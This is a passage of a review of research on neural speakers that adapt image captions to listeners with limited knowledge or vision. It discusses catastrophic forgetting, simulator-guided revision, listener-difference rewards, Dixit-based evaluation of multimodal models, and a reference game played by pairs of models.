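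The captions also named things that were not in the pictures. In the sample broccoli game, the speaker mentioned a spoon, rice and a sandwich, and some of these false captions led the layman to the right picture. Greco and colleagues could not tell whether this was the beginning of language drift. Their training method allows drift because the likelihood update makes any successful caption more probable, even a false one. A person who read about a sandwich but saw only vegetables might well choose another picture.

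### Forgetting when the speaker moves on

In a second experiment, the speakers kept what they had learned while they played through all six sets of pictures from one subject area. The adaptive speakers that kept training did worse than the fixed one, although understanding the listener should have helped here. Each area had only one missing category, so a speaker that learned to avoid "broccoli" in its first set of food pictures could have used that knowledge in the next five.

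Greco and colleagues attribute this to catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities when it trains on something new. A few updates on captions for four pictures can make the network worse at describing others. The speaker may have learned something general about the layman, but if so, the forgetting outweighed that gain. *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists learning tasks one after another among the major unresolved problems in machine learning.

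The study from which Greco and colleagues took their repeated game already contained a remedy. In *Continual Adaptation for Efficient Machine Communication*, Hawkins, Kwon and colleagues (2019) trained a listener network to learn how a human speaker described things. They chose sets of four pictures that the network could hardly tell apart and paired it with 57 people, who described each picture six times. After every message, the network received the correct answer and adjusted its weights. Its accuracy rose from 37% to 93%. Without updates, the same network stayed just above chance on the same messages, so the improvement did not come from the people alone.

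To prevent forgetting, Hawkins and colleagues added a penalty to the training:

penalty = Σ D[P_before(word) ‖ P_after(word)]

The sum runs over the words of captions for randomly chosen pictures from the whole collection. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another, and it is zero if the network would still write exactly as before. The network can therefore change how it describes the pictures in the game, but it is penalized if this changes how it describes everything else.

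Without the penalty, adapting the network to one set of pictures lowered its accuracy on people's descriptions of other sets by 10%. With the penalty, accuracy fell by 2%, and the network still improved on the pictures in the game. The likelihood update in the layman study had no such safeguard.

Hawkins and colleagues point out that if the penalty is too strong, the network will learn only how to talk about individual pictures, and nothing will carry over to similar ones. This is a drawback for a speaker with a less knowledgeable listener, because what it learns about a layman from one picture of broccoli should change how it describes every other. The speaker also needs to return to its usual way of talking when the next partner is an expert. Greco and colleagues suggest giving the speaker a separate internal listener for each partner, so that it would not have to store what it learns about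 one partner in the weights it uses with everyone.

### A small layer for each kind of listener

Bao, Ghosh and Chai (2022), in *Learning to Mediate Disparities Towards Pragmatic Communication*, avoided forgetting in another way. Their speaker has a captioning network that never changes, called long-term memory, and a small additional part, called working memory, that learns about the listener. The game uses two clip-art scenes, so random guessing would succeed 50% of the time.

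Greco and colleagues trained two kinds of limited listener. One understands only general words, such as "food" for pizza or "animal" for an owl. The other cannot see animals, and its training included no animals or words for them. The researchers treat this as a study of missing words, which is true of the first listener, but the second is closer to their layman.

The speaker works in three steps. The captioning network first writes 30 candidate captions for the target. A simulated listener with the same knowledge as the speaker then tries each caption, and the speaker discards those that lead it to the wrong scene. Finally, the small layer, which Bao and colleagues call the disparity adjustment layer, rates how well each remaining caption is likely to work with the real listener. The speaker sends the caption with the highest product:

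score = p^λ₁ × q^λ₂

Here p is the simulated listener's confidence in the target, and q is the layer's rating. The exponents λ₁ and λ₂ set the weights of p and q, and the researchers used 1 for both. The layer learns only from the game's results, +1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one.

An invented example shows why the speaker needs both parts. The target scene has a pizza and an owl, the other scene has only an owl, and the listener knows only general words.

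| Caption mentions | p | q | Score with equal weights | Score with λ₂ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pizza | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.0003 |
| Food | 0.90 | 0.8 | 0.72 | 0.29 |
| An animal | 0.55 | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

With equal weights, the speaker says "food", which the listener understands and which fits only the target. If the layer's rating counts for too much, the speaker says "animal", which the listener understands perfectly but which fits both scenes. If it counts for too little, the speaker goes back to "pizza". Likewise, when Bao and colleagues varied the weights, accuracy fell if either part dominated.

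In the real games, adding the simulated listener improved accuracy by more than 25% over plain captions, and adding the layer improved it by about another 10%. The simulated listener does not account for the real listener's limits, so the larger gain again came from discrimination. Unlike the layman study, this design separates the effect of discrimination from the effect of adapting to the listener. The speakers with and without the layer have the same captions and see the same scenes, so the last 10% must come from what the layer learned in games with this listener.

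The changes in wording suggest that the layer adapted the same captioning network to each listener it trained with. With the listener that knew only general words, the speaker used specific names such as "pizza" much less and general words about as often as before or slightly more. With the listener that could not see animals, it largely stopped mentioning animals and described hats and balls instead. The layer may also have learned something that would help anyone, such as avoiding captions that describe the scene badly, which Bao and colleagues say were common. Researchers could measure how much of the 10% is specific to each listener by training a layer with an informed listener and seeing how much that adds.

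Bao and colleagues also found that keeping the captioning network fixed was better than training everything together, as an earlier method did. They tested both approaches on thousands of pairs of scenes:

| Listener | Everything trained together | Separate layer |
|---|---|---|
| Knows only general words | 60.1% | 77.3% |
| Cannot see animals | 63.7% | 81.1% |

After correction for chance, the separate layer scored 55% and 62%, compared with 20% and 27% for joint training. Its captions were also slightly more like human ones. Training the captioning network took about 12 minutes and training a new layer took 9 to 18 minutes, whereas joint training had to start from scratch for every kind of listener.

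The layer helped the speaker more when the two scenes differed in more than four objects, presumably because the speaker then had more alternatives to mention. When the listener did not understand "left" and "right", people likewise adapted most if another description came easily. In a simplified game where the speaker sent single object names instead of sentences, accuracy with the listener that knew only general words was almost perfect, so the remaining errors with whole sentences came mostly from poor captions and the listener's trouble interpreting them.

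The layer learned much more slowly than the speaker in Greco and colleagues' layman study, which was allowed forty messages. It trained for 150 passes through tens of thousands of pairs of scenes with the same kind of listener. Bao and colleagues suggest that a speaker could store each trained layer for future use. The speaker would still have to recognise which kind of listener it had met, as the speaker in the bird game learned to do from a few practice games.

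## A speaker that tests each sentence on a simulated listener

Bao and colleagues' speaker wrote thirty captions and sent the best one. In *Speaking the Language of Your Listener*, by Ece Takmaz, Nicolo' Brandizzi and colleagues, the speaker starts with a single draft. A second network, the simulator, predicts which picture the listener would choose after reading it. If the predicted choice is wrong, the speaker changes the plan behind the sentence and writes another. Horton and Keysar's monitoring account describes people drafting, checking and revising in the same order. Takmaz and colleagues give the example of a physics teacher who explains an early model of the atom to young students by comparing it to a plum pudding.

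### Listeners trained on one subject

The photographs and descriptions come from PhotoBook, a chat game in which two partners find out which pictures they share. *The PhotoBook Dataset* (Haber, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2019) contains 2,506 games played by people online. Each player sees six similar photographs, three highlighted, and labels each highlighted one as shared or not shared. The same photographs recur over five rounds. Players got 28.6 of 30 labels right on average, and their descriptions got shorter over the rounds. In one game, a long question about a boy in a teal shirt holding a bear became "Teal shirt boy?"

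Takmaz and colleagues extracted the descriptions from these chats without the surrounding conversation. A speaker trained on them learns to write in fragments, some of which made sense only to a partner who had played the earlier rounds.

The photographs in any one game show the same two main kinds of object, such as a person and an umbrella. The researchers grouped the 30 pairings into five domains with as little shared vocabulary as possible, then trained one listener on each domain. The last two columns show how often each listener found the target from descriptions that people had written.

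| Listener's domain | Photographs | Descriptions | Different words | Accuracy, known domain | Accuracy, unknown domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Appliances | 36 | 4,310 | 1,271 | 84.1% | 20.3% |
| Food | 36 | 5,682 | 1,646 | 85.4% | 17.7% |
| Indoor | 96 | 12,088 | 2,477 | 82.9% | 19.1% |
| Outdoor | 108 | 16,427 | 2,858 | 84.0% | 19.6% |
| Vehicles | 48 | 7,234 | 1,738 | 79.0% | 18.5% |

The averages, 83.08% for known domains and 19.05% for unknown ones, come to 80% and 3% after correction for chance (16.67%).

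A listener scores each of the six photographs against the description and picks the one with the highest score. It starts with no vocabulary and learns only the words in its own domain's descriptions. It receives every other word as the same placeholder. If neither "bus" nor "motorcycle" occurred in the food descriptions, the food listener cannot tell them apart.

These listeners' knowledge is narrower than the names of their domains suggest. Each photograph has about 140 descriptions, which the researchers split at random between training and testing, so nearly every test photograph must also have appeared in training with other descriptions. The food domain has only 36 photographs, and the food listener's 85% score doesn't show how well it would do with new ones.

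### Predicting the listener's choice

The speaker learned from all five domains. It turns the six photographs and the identity of the target into a start state, a list of 512 numbers, and then writes the sentence word by word from that state. If a human player described the target earlier in the game, the speaker also uses that description to set the start state.

The simulator receives the photographs, the draft and the start state. The researchers trained it to predict which photograph the listener would choose, right or wrong. They trained one simulator for each of the five listeners, and a generic one for a listener that had learned from every domain. The table shows how often the simulators predicted the choice correctly.

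| Simulator | All drafts | Drafts where the listener chose correctly | Drafts where the listener chose wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 70.0% | 85.2% | 54.7% |
| Listener-specific, known domain | 78.2% | 88.1% | 67.4% |
| Listener-specific, unknown domains | 72.8% | 73.7% | 72.6% |

The last row is surprisingly high. The simulator correctly predicts which of six options the listener will choose nearly three times in four, even though the listener finds the target barely more often than chance. The listener's mistakes follow a pattern, which a speaker needs in order to anticipate them. But the listener is a frozen network that always gives the same answer to the same input, so a confused person would probably be harder to predict.

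### From one draft to the next

For each target, the speaker goes through a loop:

1. It writes a draft from the start state.
2. The simulator gives each of the six photographs a probability of being the listener's choice.
3. If the target has the highest probability, the loop ends and the draft goes to the real listener.
4. Otherwise, the program computes a loss, which is larger the less likely the simulator thinks the target is.
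5. It changes the start state slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and the speaker writes a new draft.

The loop also ends after a fixed maximum number of steps, and the latest draft then goes to the listener anyway. The loss is the cross-entropy:

loss = −log P(target)

Suppose the simulator gives the target a probability of 10% and another photograph 60%. The loss is 2.3, and the program changes the 512 numbers to reduce it. If the simulator then gives the target 35% and no other photograph more than 30%, the loss is 1.05 and the loop ends, because the target only has to be the most likely choice. The speaker may therefore send a sentence that, by the simulator's estimate, will fail about two times in three.

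Because the speaker chooses words with some randomness, two drafts could differ by chance. The researchers reset the random number generator before every draft, so any change in wording comes from the change in the start state.

The simulator needs the start state so that the program can work out which way to adjust the state's 512 numbers, by tracing how a small change in each would affect the loss. It can't trace this through the sentence, because a tiny change in the state usually leaves a word as it was and occasionally replaces it with another. Takmaz and colleagues therefore gave the simulator two parallel inputs, the words and the start state, and combined the results by multiplication. The correction travels back only through the start state.

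Changing the start state can raise the simulator's estimate directly, even if the new sentence is no better than the old one. The loop may therefore end because of a change in the speaker's internal numbers, although the real listener receives only the sentence.

### Why the language model stays frozen

The speaker's weights never change during the loop. Each adjustment lasts for one sentence, and the next target begins from an ordinary start state. The speaker therefore avoids the forgetting that hampered Greco and colleagues' speaker, and it can switch from a food listener to a vehicles listener by switching simulators. Because every version of the speaker uses the same language model, any difference in accuracy between versions must come from the simulator.

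The method comes from work on controlling the topic and tone of text. In *Plug and Play Language Models*, Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019) left GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, unchanged and attached a small classifier to it, which could be as simple as a list of words about science. At each new word, the classifier's gradients adjusted the model's stored record of the text so far, typically three to ten times, before the model continued. Given the opening "The potato", the model wrote a chip recipe when steered towards positive sentiment and a warning about getting fat when steered towards negative sentiment. Takmaz and colleagues replaced the classifier with a simulated listener and adjusted only the state from which the sentence starts.

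Dathathri and colleagues warn that the classifier, if left unchecked, soon pushes the model into unnatural text that it scores highly. To guard against this, they added a penalty that kept the altered model's word probabilities close to the original's, then blended the two sets of probabilities before choosing each word. The PhotoBook speaker has a weaker safeguard, the earlier human description, which exists only if the photograph has already come up in that game.

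Researchers have since applied this kind of steering to larger models and used it to study how they interpret language. *Continuous Interpretive Steering for Scalar Diversity* (2026) alters a language model's internal activations, again without changing its weights, to study inferences such as the one from "some" to "not all".

### Known and unknown domains

Takmaz and colleagues tested the speaker without a simulator, with the generic simulator, and with the simulator of the listener it was addressing. They averaged the figures over five runs.

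| Speaker | Unknown domains | Known domains | Accuracy gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No simulator | 19.06% | 52.30% | 33.2 points |
| Generic simulator | 19.11% | 65.09% | 46.0 points |
| Listener-specific simulator | 26.74% | 71.77% | 45.0 points |

The listener-specific simulator raised accuracy on unknown domains by 7.7 points, or 23% of the original 33-point gap between known and unknown domains. The standard deviation between runs was at most about 2 points, so the rise isn't noise. Although the speaker is supposed to help listeners with what they don't know, accuracy on known domains rose more, by 19.5 points, so the gap grew to 45 points.

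Much of that larger gain came from repairing the speaker's own descriptions. On known domains, the listeners found the target 83% of the time from human descriptions but only 52% of the time from the speaker's. The generic simulator recovered 13 of those 31 points, and the specific one recovered 19. On unknown domains, the speaker's first drafts did exactly as badly as human descriptions because both were full of words that the listener received as blanks. The generic simulator did not help here because it predicted the choices of a listener that understood every domain, so it did not reject food words meant for the vehicles listener.

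The widening gap is weaker evidence against adaptation than it would be in a full two-by-two test, because the researchers showed each informed listener sentences written with a simulation of that listener, and not the sentences meant for novices. The comparison between the generic and specific simulators is more useful. Simulating the actual listener added 7.6 points on unknown domains and 6.7 on known ones, so it helped about equally whether or not the listener knew the domain.

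Part of the benefit may have come from modelling this particular network's quirks. Researchers could test this by training a second food listener from a different random start and sending it the sentences written for the first. If the speaker had adapted to a listener that knows only food, the second listener should benefit as well.

The gains on unknown domains were also oddly uniform, between 7.7 and 8.8 points for each of the five listeners. The outdoor listener gained slightly less than the appliances listener, even though the outdoor domain has more than twice as many words. A speaker searching for descriptions in the listener's own vocabulary should have had more words to choose from with the outdoor listener.

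### How good the revised sentences were

The published figures allow a rough estimate of how well the revisions worked. First drafts that the simulator approves go straight to the listener, so any improvement must come from the drafts it rejects. If the simulator's wrong predictions are spread evenly over the five other photographs, its accuracy gives the approximate shares of approved and rejected drafts.

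| Out of 100 targets | Unknown domains | Known domains |
|---|---|---|
| First drafts the simulator approves | 18 | 49 |
| Of these, the listener chooses correctly | 14 | 46 |
| First drafts the simulator rejects | 82 | 51 |
| Of these, the listener would have chosen correctly anyway | 5 | 6 |
| Of these, the listener chooses correctly after revision | 13 | 26 |

After revision, the listener found the target for 13 of 82 rejected drafts (16%) on unknown domains and 26 of 51 (51%) on known domains. Ordinary first drafts succeed 19% and 52% of the time. By this estimate, the revised sentences were no better than fresh attempts by a speaker that knew nothing about the listener. The gain came from replacing drafts that were very likely to fail with average ones. The simulator was good at detecting sentences that wouldn't work, which requires a model of this listener, but there is little sign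 that it helped the speaker write better ones. A version that wrote a new random draft after each rejection would test this directly.

The estimate also shows how much the simulator's accuracy fell during the loop. When it approved a first draft on an unknown domain, it was right about three times in four. If most revised drafts also ended with its approval, that approval was right only about one time in six. If the loop usually ran out of steps, the simulator often still rejected the adjusted drafts. Both probably happened, and the published averages don't separate them. In both cases, the start state had moved away from the states on which the researchers had trained the simulator.

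The researchers also tried letting the loop run until the real listener chose correctly, which they compare to live interaction. For the listener trained on food, this raised accuracy on the four unknown domains from about 26% to an average of 38%. The comparison favors the loop, because the listener gets several chances and needs to succeed only once. Random guessing among six photographs would succeed at least once in two independent tries 31% of the time, and in three tries 42%.

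### What happens to the start state and the words

To see how the adjustments changed the speaker, the researchers trained two simple classifiers to read information from its start state. Before any adjustment, the first identified the photograph's domain perfectly, while the second identified the listener's domain no better than chance, because the speaker had no information yet about who was listening. With adjustment, the first classifier became less and less accurate, and after three adjustments the second identified the listener's domain almost perfectly. Takmaz and colleagues conclude that information about the listener replaces information about the picture.

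The evidence that the speaker's state gains information about the listener is stronger than the evidence that it loses information about the picture. The researchers trained a new listener classifier after every adjustment but kept using the original picture classifier, which had learned only from unadjusted states. The adjusted states might still have encoded the picture's domain in a form that the old classifier could not detect. The speaker's words suggest that they did, since the share of words specific to the picture's domain rose during the loop, along with the share specific to the listener's. The listener evidence is also limited, because each of the five simulators pushes the start state in its own direction. A classifier could tell the listeners apart by that direction alone, even if the state did not represent what each listener knows.

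Compared with unsuccessful sentences, successful ones used earlier-learned words and a smaller share of words from the picture's domain, which the listener lacked (t statistics of about −29). They also used a larger share of words from the listener's own domain, but this difference was much weaker (about 6).

As the loop went on, however, the speaker used words that people learn at a later age on average. The researchers suspect that the sentences became too abstract, which may have limited the gains. Selection could also explain the trend, because easy targets leave the loop early and later drafts increasingly describe photographs for which the speaker has found no simple wording. The speaker's vocabulary also became more varied than that of the human players, with more proper nouns and fewer words like "the" and "a".

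### "Pink donuts" and "must bookshelves in the salad?"

Takmaz and colleagues give two examples that show the method at its best and at its worst. In one, the target is an outdoor photograph of a pink food truck, and the listener knows only food. A human player had called it "the pink food truck again" and mentioned a lady in a white shirt. The speaker's first draft was "girl at black phone, red truck, brown hair, pink". After the loop, it wrote "pink donuts". The donuts are visible in the photograph, a listener trained on food knows the word, and the message no longer mentions the truck. An expert who knew the listener could hardly have done better, and a person could use the message too.

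In the other example, the target is a plate of salad and the listener knows only indoor scenes. The first draft mentioned a "lime green shaped greens, a salad", and the final sentence was "must bookshelves in the salad?" In the paper's opening illustration, the speaker writes "Bookshelves in background", which would be a sensible way to point out a salad to someone who knows rooms and not food. The actual output also mentions bookshelves, but in a nonsensical sentence that keeps the word "salad". If that word never occurred in the indoor descriptions, the listener received it as a blank, and "bookshelves" may have been the only useful word in the sentence.

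The second sentence looks like language drift, but this speaker's weights stay the same, so the drift can't build up from one sentence to the next as it can during training. The same pressure still applies, because the simulator rewards any wording that makes the predicted choice correct, grammatical or not. The researchers found that many of the adapted sentences were unnatural. They attribute this partly to the speaker itself, a small network whose first drafts were often clumsy, and suggest rewarding fluency or using human feedback.

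Both examples are sentences that the simulator approved. Its approval alone isn't evidence that the real listener went on to find the picture.

### What the speaker is given in advance

The researchers choose the simulator for the speaker, so, unlike Zhu and colleagues' speaker, it never has to infer the listener's type from play. It would need a similar ability to choose a simulator for a stranger. It is unknown how much the wrong simulator would reduce the speaker's success.

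Each kind of listener also needs its own simulator, trained on that listener's choices. Five were enough here because each listener knew exactly one domain. A listener who knew both food and vehicles would need another, and covering every combination of the five domains would take 31. People's knowledge doesn't divide neatly into domains either. The five domains also share some words and kinds of picture, which the researchers acknowledge may have made some sentences easier to adapt than others.

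A general language model that could play any kind of novice would remove the need for separate simulators. *Large Language Models as Students Who Think Aloud* (2026) compared models' reasoning with recordings of real learners talking through problems, and found the models too coherent, too verbose and too confident. Models learn mostly from experts' explanations, so they may reproduce beginners' misunderstandings poorly. A simulated novice that understands too much would approve sentences that real novices can't follow. The PhotoBook simulators avoid this because they learn from the listener's own mistakes.

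Takmaz's doctoral thesis, *Visual and Linguistic Processes in Deep Neural Networks* (2024), which includes the study, describes further limits. The speaker sends one message and gets no feedback on what the listener did with it, whereas the people who played PhotoBook could ask questions and correct each other. The program that extracted the descriptions from the chats may have introduced errors. The networks are also small by current standards. The researchers trained them from scratch to control exactly what each listener knew, since a large pretrained model would already have knowledge of all five domains.

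No person read the adapted sentences. Ekpo and colleagues make this their main criticism, because the listeners' differences come from how the researchers trained them, and people with different knowledge might not respond in the same way. They also incorrectly describe the listeners as large language models. Wright and Suhr found that one speaker trained with a machine listener did well with another machine but less well with people.

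*Direct Preference Optimization for Adaptive Concept-based Explanations* (2025) comes closer to the missing test. The researchers trained speakers on neural listeners, then asked people to identify bird species from the speakers' explanations. People did better with speakers that took the simulated listener into account, especially one adapted to talk only about the head, colours and patterns. The researchers chose the five species from those the simulated listeners identified most accurately, so the result shows that people benefit where the simulation already works well. It doesn't show how people would fare with a sentence like the ungrammatical one about the bookshelves, which passed its simulator's test.

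## A speaker rewarded when one listener understands and another does not

Much of the gain in the PhotoBook study came from replacing poor captions, which would have helped any listener. In *Know your audience*, Aaditya Singh, David Ding and colleagues separated adaptation to a particular listener from general caption quality by judging every caption on two listeners at once.

In Dixit, the board game behind their reward, one player, the storyteller, secretly picks a card with a surreal picture from their hand and gives a clue to it. The other players each add a card that might also fit the clue, then vote on which card was the storyteller's. *Creative Captioning* (Kunda and Rabkina, 2020) proposed the game as a challenge for AI and wrote out the storyteller's score, which is 3 points if at least one voter, but not every voter, finds the card, and 0 otherwise. The storyteller therefore scores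 0 if the clue describes the picture so fully that everyone finds the card, or is so obscure that nobody does.

### Turning Dixit into a measure

Dixit's rule is a poor measure of communication because guessing can satisfy it. In a four-player game, each of the three voters chooses among three cards, since nobody may vote for their own. If all three guessed blindly, some but not all of them would find the right card in two thirds of rounds (1 − 8/27 − 1/27). *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (Kommers, Mihai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the vote split this way in 60% of 200 rounds that people had played online. In the paper's pilot studies, vague clues satisfied the rule when one judge found the card by luck.

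Singh and colleagues fixed in advance which listener should understand:

reward = accuracy of the first listener − accuracy of the second listener

In a single game, the speaker earns 1 if only the first listener finds the target, −1 if only the second does, and 0 if both or neither do. A message that is equally clear to both listeners therefore earns an average of 0, whether both guess blindly or both always succeed.

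The speaker is rewarded for widening the accuracy gap between the two listeners, whereas a helpful speaker would try to narrow it. The game tests whether the speaker can distinguish information that both listeners can use from information that only one can. Helping a listener who knows less requires this ability, but the game doesn't show a speaker giving that help.

### The speaker and its two listeners

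The speaker has three parts. CLIP, a network that learned to match pictures with their captions, turns the target into numbers. A small attention-based network called an adapter converts these numbers into input for a large language model, which writes the caption. Only the adapter learns during the game.

The two frozen listeners choose among the target and three distractors, so chance accuracy is 25%. One sees the original pictures, and the other sees them cropped, blurred or in grey, depending on the experiment. The researchers therefore know exactly what the second listener is missing and can check whether the speaker's words match it.

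The speaker never receives an example of a good caption and learns only from the reward. A common rule for this kind of learning, which *Emergent Natural Language with Communication Games for Improving Image Captioning Capabilities* (2025) applies to a game with one listener, is to minimise

loss = −(1/T) Σ log P(word) × (reward − b)

The sum runs over the T words of a caption. P(word) is the probability the speaker gave each word it wrote, and b is a baseline such as the average of past rewards. Training makes a caption more likely if its reward is above b and less likely if it is below.

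### What the speaker learned to mention

An invented example shows what the reward favours. The target is a red shirt, and the distractors are a blue shirt, green trousers and a yellow shoe. The grey listener cannot use colour words, and the blurred one cannot recognise shapes. Each listener guesses among the pictures it cannot rule out.

| Caption | Normal listener | Grey listener | Blurred listener | Reward with grey listener | Reward with blurred listener |
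|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Shirt" | 50% | 50% | 25% | 0 | 0.25 |
| "Red" | 100% | 25% | 100% | 0.75 | 0 |
| "Red shirt" | 100% | 50% | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

When paired with the grey listener, the speaker should say "red" and leave out "shirt", because "shirt" would help both listeners. When paired with the blurred listener, it should say "shirt" and leave out the colour.

The trained speakers shifted toward colour words when the second listener saw grey pictures, toward object names when it saw blurred ones, and toward mentioning things outside the crop when it saw cropped ones. In the blurred case, the shift came mainly from dropping colour words, while the use of object words held steady. The second listener could have used those colour words, so a speaker trying to help it would have kept them.

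The next table gives the accuracy difference between the two listeners on coloured pictures of clothing and on ordinary photographs, and compares it with the best result the researchers got by prompting.

| Pictures | Best prompt | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured clothing | 0.174 | 0.422 |
| Photographs | 0.019 | 0.156 |

If the first listener always succeeded and the second guessed at random, their success rates would differ by 0.75. After training, the difference reached 56% of that on clothing and 21% on photographs. A speaker could exceed 0.75 only by steering the second listener towards a distractor, so that this listener did worse than chance.

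The prompted speaker's 0.174 may not show adaptation, because a listener with degraded pictures may do worse with any caption. The increase after training is better evidence. Both listeners receive the same captions, so subtracting the prompted speaker's entry from the trained speaker's gives the result of the two-by-two test. The trained captions favoured the first listener more than the prompted ones did, by 25 points on clothing and 14 points on photographs.

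The small difference for prompted captions of photographs also suggests why the second task was harder. A listener that sees a photograph blurred or in grey can probably still use some of its many clues, so the speaker has to find the few that this listener can't see.

Singh and colleagues also tested speakers trained on clothing with photographs, without further training, and the specialisation carried over. This makes a private code less likely, because a code for particular garments would be useless for other kinds of scene. The result fits a simpler explanation, that the adapter had learned a general habit such as mentioning colour. But the researchers also found some odd cues, including the word "background", which a person would seldom use to pick out a picture.

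### The same game with one listener

When the researchers rewarded the speaker only for one listener's success, its captions became clearer but it did not specialise. In the table of invented captions, a normal listener finds the target equally well from "red" and "red shirt", so a reward based only on that listener gives the speaker no reason to drop "shirt".

*Cross-Domain Image Captioning with Discriminative Finetuning* (Dessì, Bevilacqua and colleagues, 2023) tests the reward for a single listener on a larger scale. A captioning network learned from a frozen CLIP listener that had to use each caption to find the target among 100 pictures. This training raised the listener's accuracy from 82.5% to 94.4% on Conceptual Captions, a collection of web images with their accompanying text. The listener's accuracy with the original human-written captions was 81.6%.

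The captions also became plainer. For one image, the network had reproduced the web caption "digital art selected for the #", and after training it wrote "a boy in a pond with a lot of stars". People were better at picking out the pictures with the new captions than with the old or human-written ones.

These captions were clearer to both a network and people, which is useful but isn't adaptation to either. Their similarity to human captions also doesn't show whether they were adapted to a listener or just clearer in general. CIDEr, a standard score of that similarity, fell from 87 to 55 on Conceptual Captions but rose from 37 to 53 when the same network described pictures from another collection, MS-COCO. The training had removed the habits of one captioning style, and it did not depend on what a particular listener lacked.

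A speaker trained with a single listener can still adapt to some extent if that listener's knowledge is limited, as in Bao and colleagues' study. But with one listener, the score rises for both reasons, and researchers need extra comparisons to separate them. With two listeners, anything that helps both equally cancels out of the reward.

### A rising reward and two falling accuracies

On photographs, the reward rose during training even though both listeners became less accurate. The second listener lost more accuracy than the first, so the difference between them grew.

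The invented example shows the same pattern. If the speaker switches from "red shirt" to "shirt" to exclude the blurred listener, the reward rises from 0 to 0.25. The blurred listener's accuracy falls from 100% to 25%, and the normal listener's falls from 100% to 50%. The reward weighs a point lost by the blurred listener the same as a point gained by the normal one, so the speaker can increase its reward by making its message worse for both, as long as the blurred listener's accuracy falls more.

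A general loss of clarity is unlikely to explain the result, because vaguer captions would pull both listeners' accuracies towards 25% and so tend to narrow the difference. The exception is when the first listener starts near 100%, because vagueness would then hurt the weaker listener first. Telling these cases apart requires both accuracies, which the reward alone doesn't show. A difference of 0.16 could come from accuracies of 95% and 79%, or of 45% and 29%, and the intended listener usually understands the speaker only in the first case.

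One possible remedy is to subtract only a fraction w of the second listener's accuracy. Against the blurred listener, "red" would then earn 1 − w and "shirt" would earn 0.5 − 0.25w, so the speaker would keep the colour whenever w is below two thirds. It would still drop "shirt" against the grey listener, since that doesn't lower the normal listener's accuracy. But it would no longer specialise against the blurred listener, because with these pictures it can't do so without lowering the normal listener's accuracy.

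### Asking for a divided audience

Prompting did much worse than training in this study, but the study used models from 2022. Newer multimodal models have played Dixit itself. In a small test with three games, Balepur, Nguyen and Ki (2025, *Can They Dixit?*) played against OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, which averaged more points than one of them and fewer than the other two. Across their games, models mostly described what was in the picture, in captions averaging 11 tokens. People's captions averaged fewer than 4 tokens and often relied on outside knowledge, such as "Rapunzel".

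Kommers and colleagues gave six openly available models, with between 9 and 35 billion parameters, the target cards from 350 rounds that people had played. Two other models rated each clue as too vague, too specific or in between. On a smaller sample, their ratings agreed with those of five human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another. When the prompt gave only the rules, the raters judged between 28% and 93% of the clues too specific, depending on the model that wrote them, compared with 2% of the human clues.

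A second prompt told the models to consider how the other players would perceive the clue, to prefer figurative language, and to aim for two correct votes out of four. This cut the share of overspecific clues from 93% to 12% for the worst model, GLM-4.6V-Flash. Google's Gemma 3 became nearly indistinguishable from people on this measure. Kommers and colleagues think that larger models could probably do the task as it stands.

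A clue can be suitably vague without exploiting any difference between the players. "Lost in quiet contemplation" makes a picture harder for everybody to find. One person described the same picture as "Let it go", after the song from the film *Frozen*, and three of the four other players found the card. That clue favours people who know the film. The raters judged that 43% of the human clues needed such cultural knowledge, against 3.9% of the models' clues, and the second prompt made no clear difference. However, the models knew nothing about their audience, so the low figure doesn't show that they couldn't use this knowledge if they knew who had it.

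### Blurred vision and missing knowledge

The clues that people give in Dixit often depend on concepts, whereas the second listener in *Know your audience* has a perceptual gap, like the colour-blind listeners in the bird game. Its knowledge of words and objects is intact, so it knows what red means, but it receives pictures without any red. One habit works for this listener on nearly every picture, which may be why specialisation transferred so readily from clothing to photographs. A listener that doesn't know broccoli needs different treatment only when broccoli is in the picture, so the speaker has to recognise when it is there.

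Learning also took thousands of training steps, and what the speaker learned about its two listeners was stored in the adapter's weights. Unlike the speaker in the bird game, it could not work out from a few exchanges what a new listener was missing.

No people took part as listeners, so the results don't show whether a colour-blind person, for instance, would also fail to understand the captions. Kommers and colleagues compared a panel of four vision-language models with the people who had voted in 200 real rounds of Dixit. The two audiences split over almost the same share of clues, 60.5% and 60.0%. But their results on individual clues were only weakly correlated (0.29), and they agreed hardly more often than chance on whether a clue would split the vote.

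## Multimodal models that succeed without adapting to their partner

Singh and colleagues had to train their speaker because prompting had little effect on the models of 2022. Current multimodal models can play reference games from written instructions alone, and they often win. But they can win without taking account of their partner, because a sufficiently detailed description can work for almost anyone. To test whether models adapt, researchers have compared pairs of models with pairs of people, who change how they talk as they get used to each other.

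### How two people settle on a label

People who repeatedly describe the same things to one partner use fewer and fewer words, as the tangram directors did before arriving at "the ice skater". In 1996 Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called such a label a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two partners to see an object in a particular way. The pact holds only between them, unlike an ordinary word, which a whole community shares. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) had people identify photographs of baskets for one another. One pair settled on "scary rodent" for a basket, and another referred back to "the one we worked hard on last time", which only someone who had been there could understand.

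Robert Hawkins, Michael Frank and Noah Goodman found in 2020 that speakers shorten their messages by dropping whole phrases at once after the listener shows understanding. Words such as "the" and "with" disappear, leaving mostly nouns and other content words.

Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, measured these changes in the KTH Tangrams corpus, a collection of spoken games between 42 pairs of people. Both players see a board of 20 coloured tangram pieces. One player, the informant, also sees which piece is the target and describes it, and the guesser tries to click on it. A right choice earns a point and the players swap roles, while a wrong one loses two points and the round continues until the guesser finds the target. Each piece is the target about four times per session.

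### GPT-5 in the same game

The researchers then had pairs of models play the game. Models can't click, so each piece carried a two-letter tag that the guesser could name to the program running the game. If the informant mentioned the target's tag, which the rules forbade, the program ended the session immediately.

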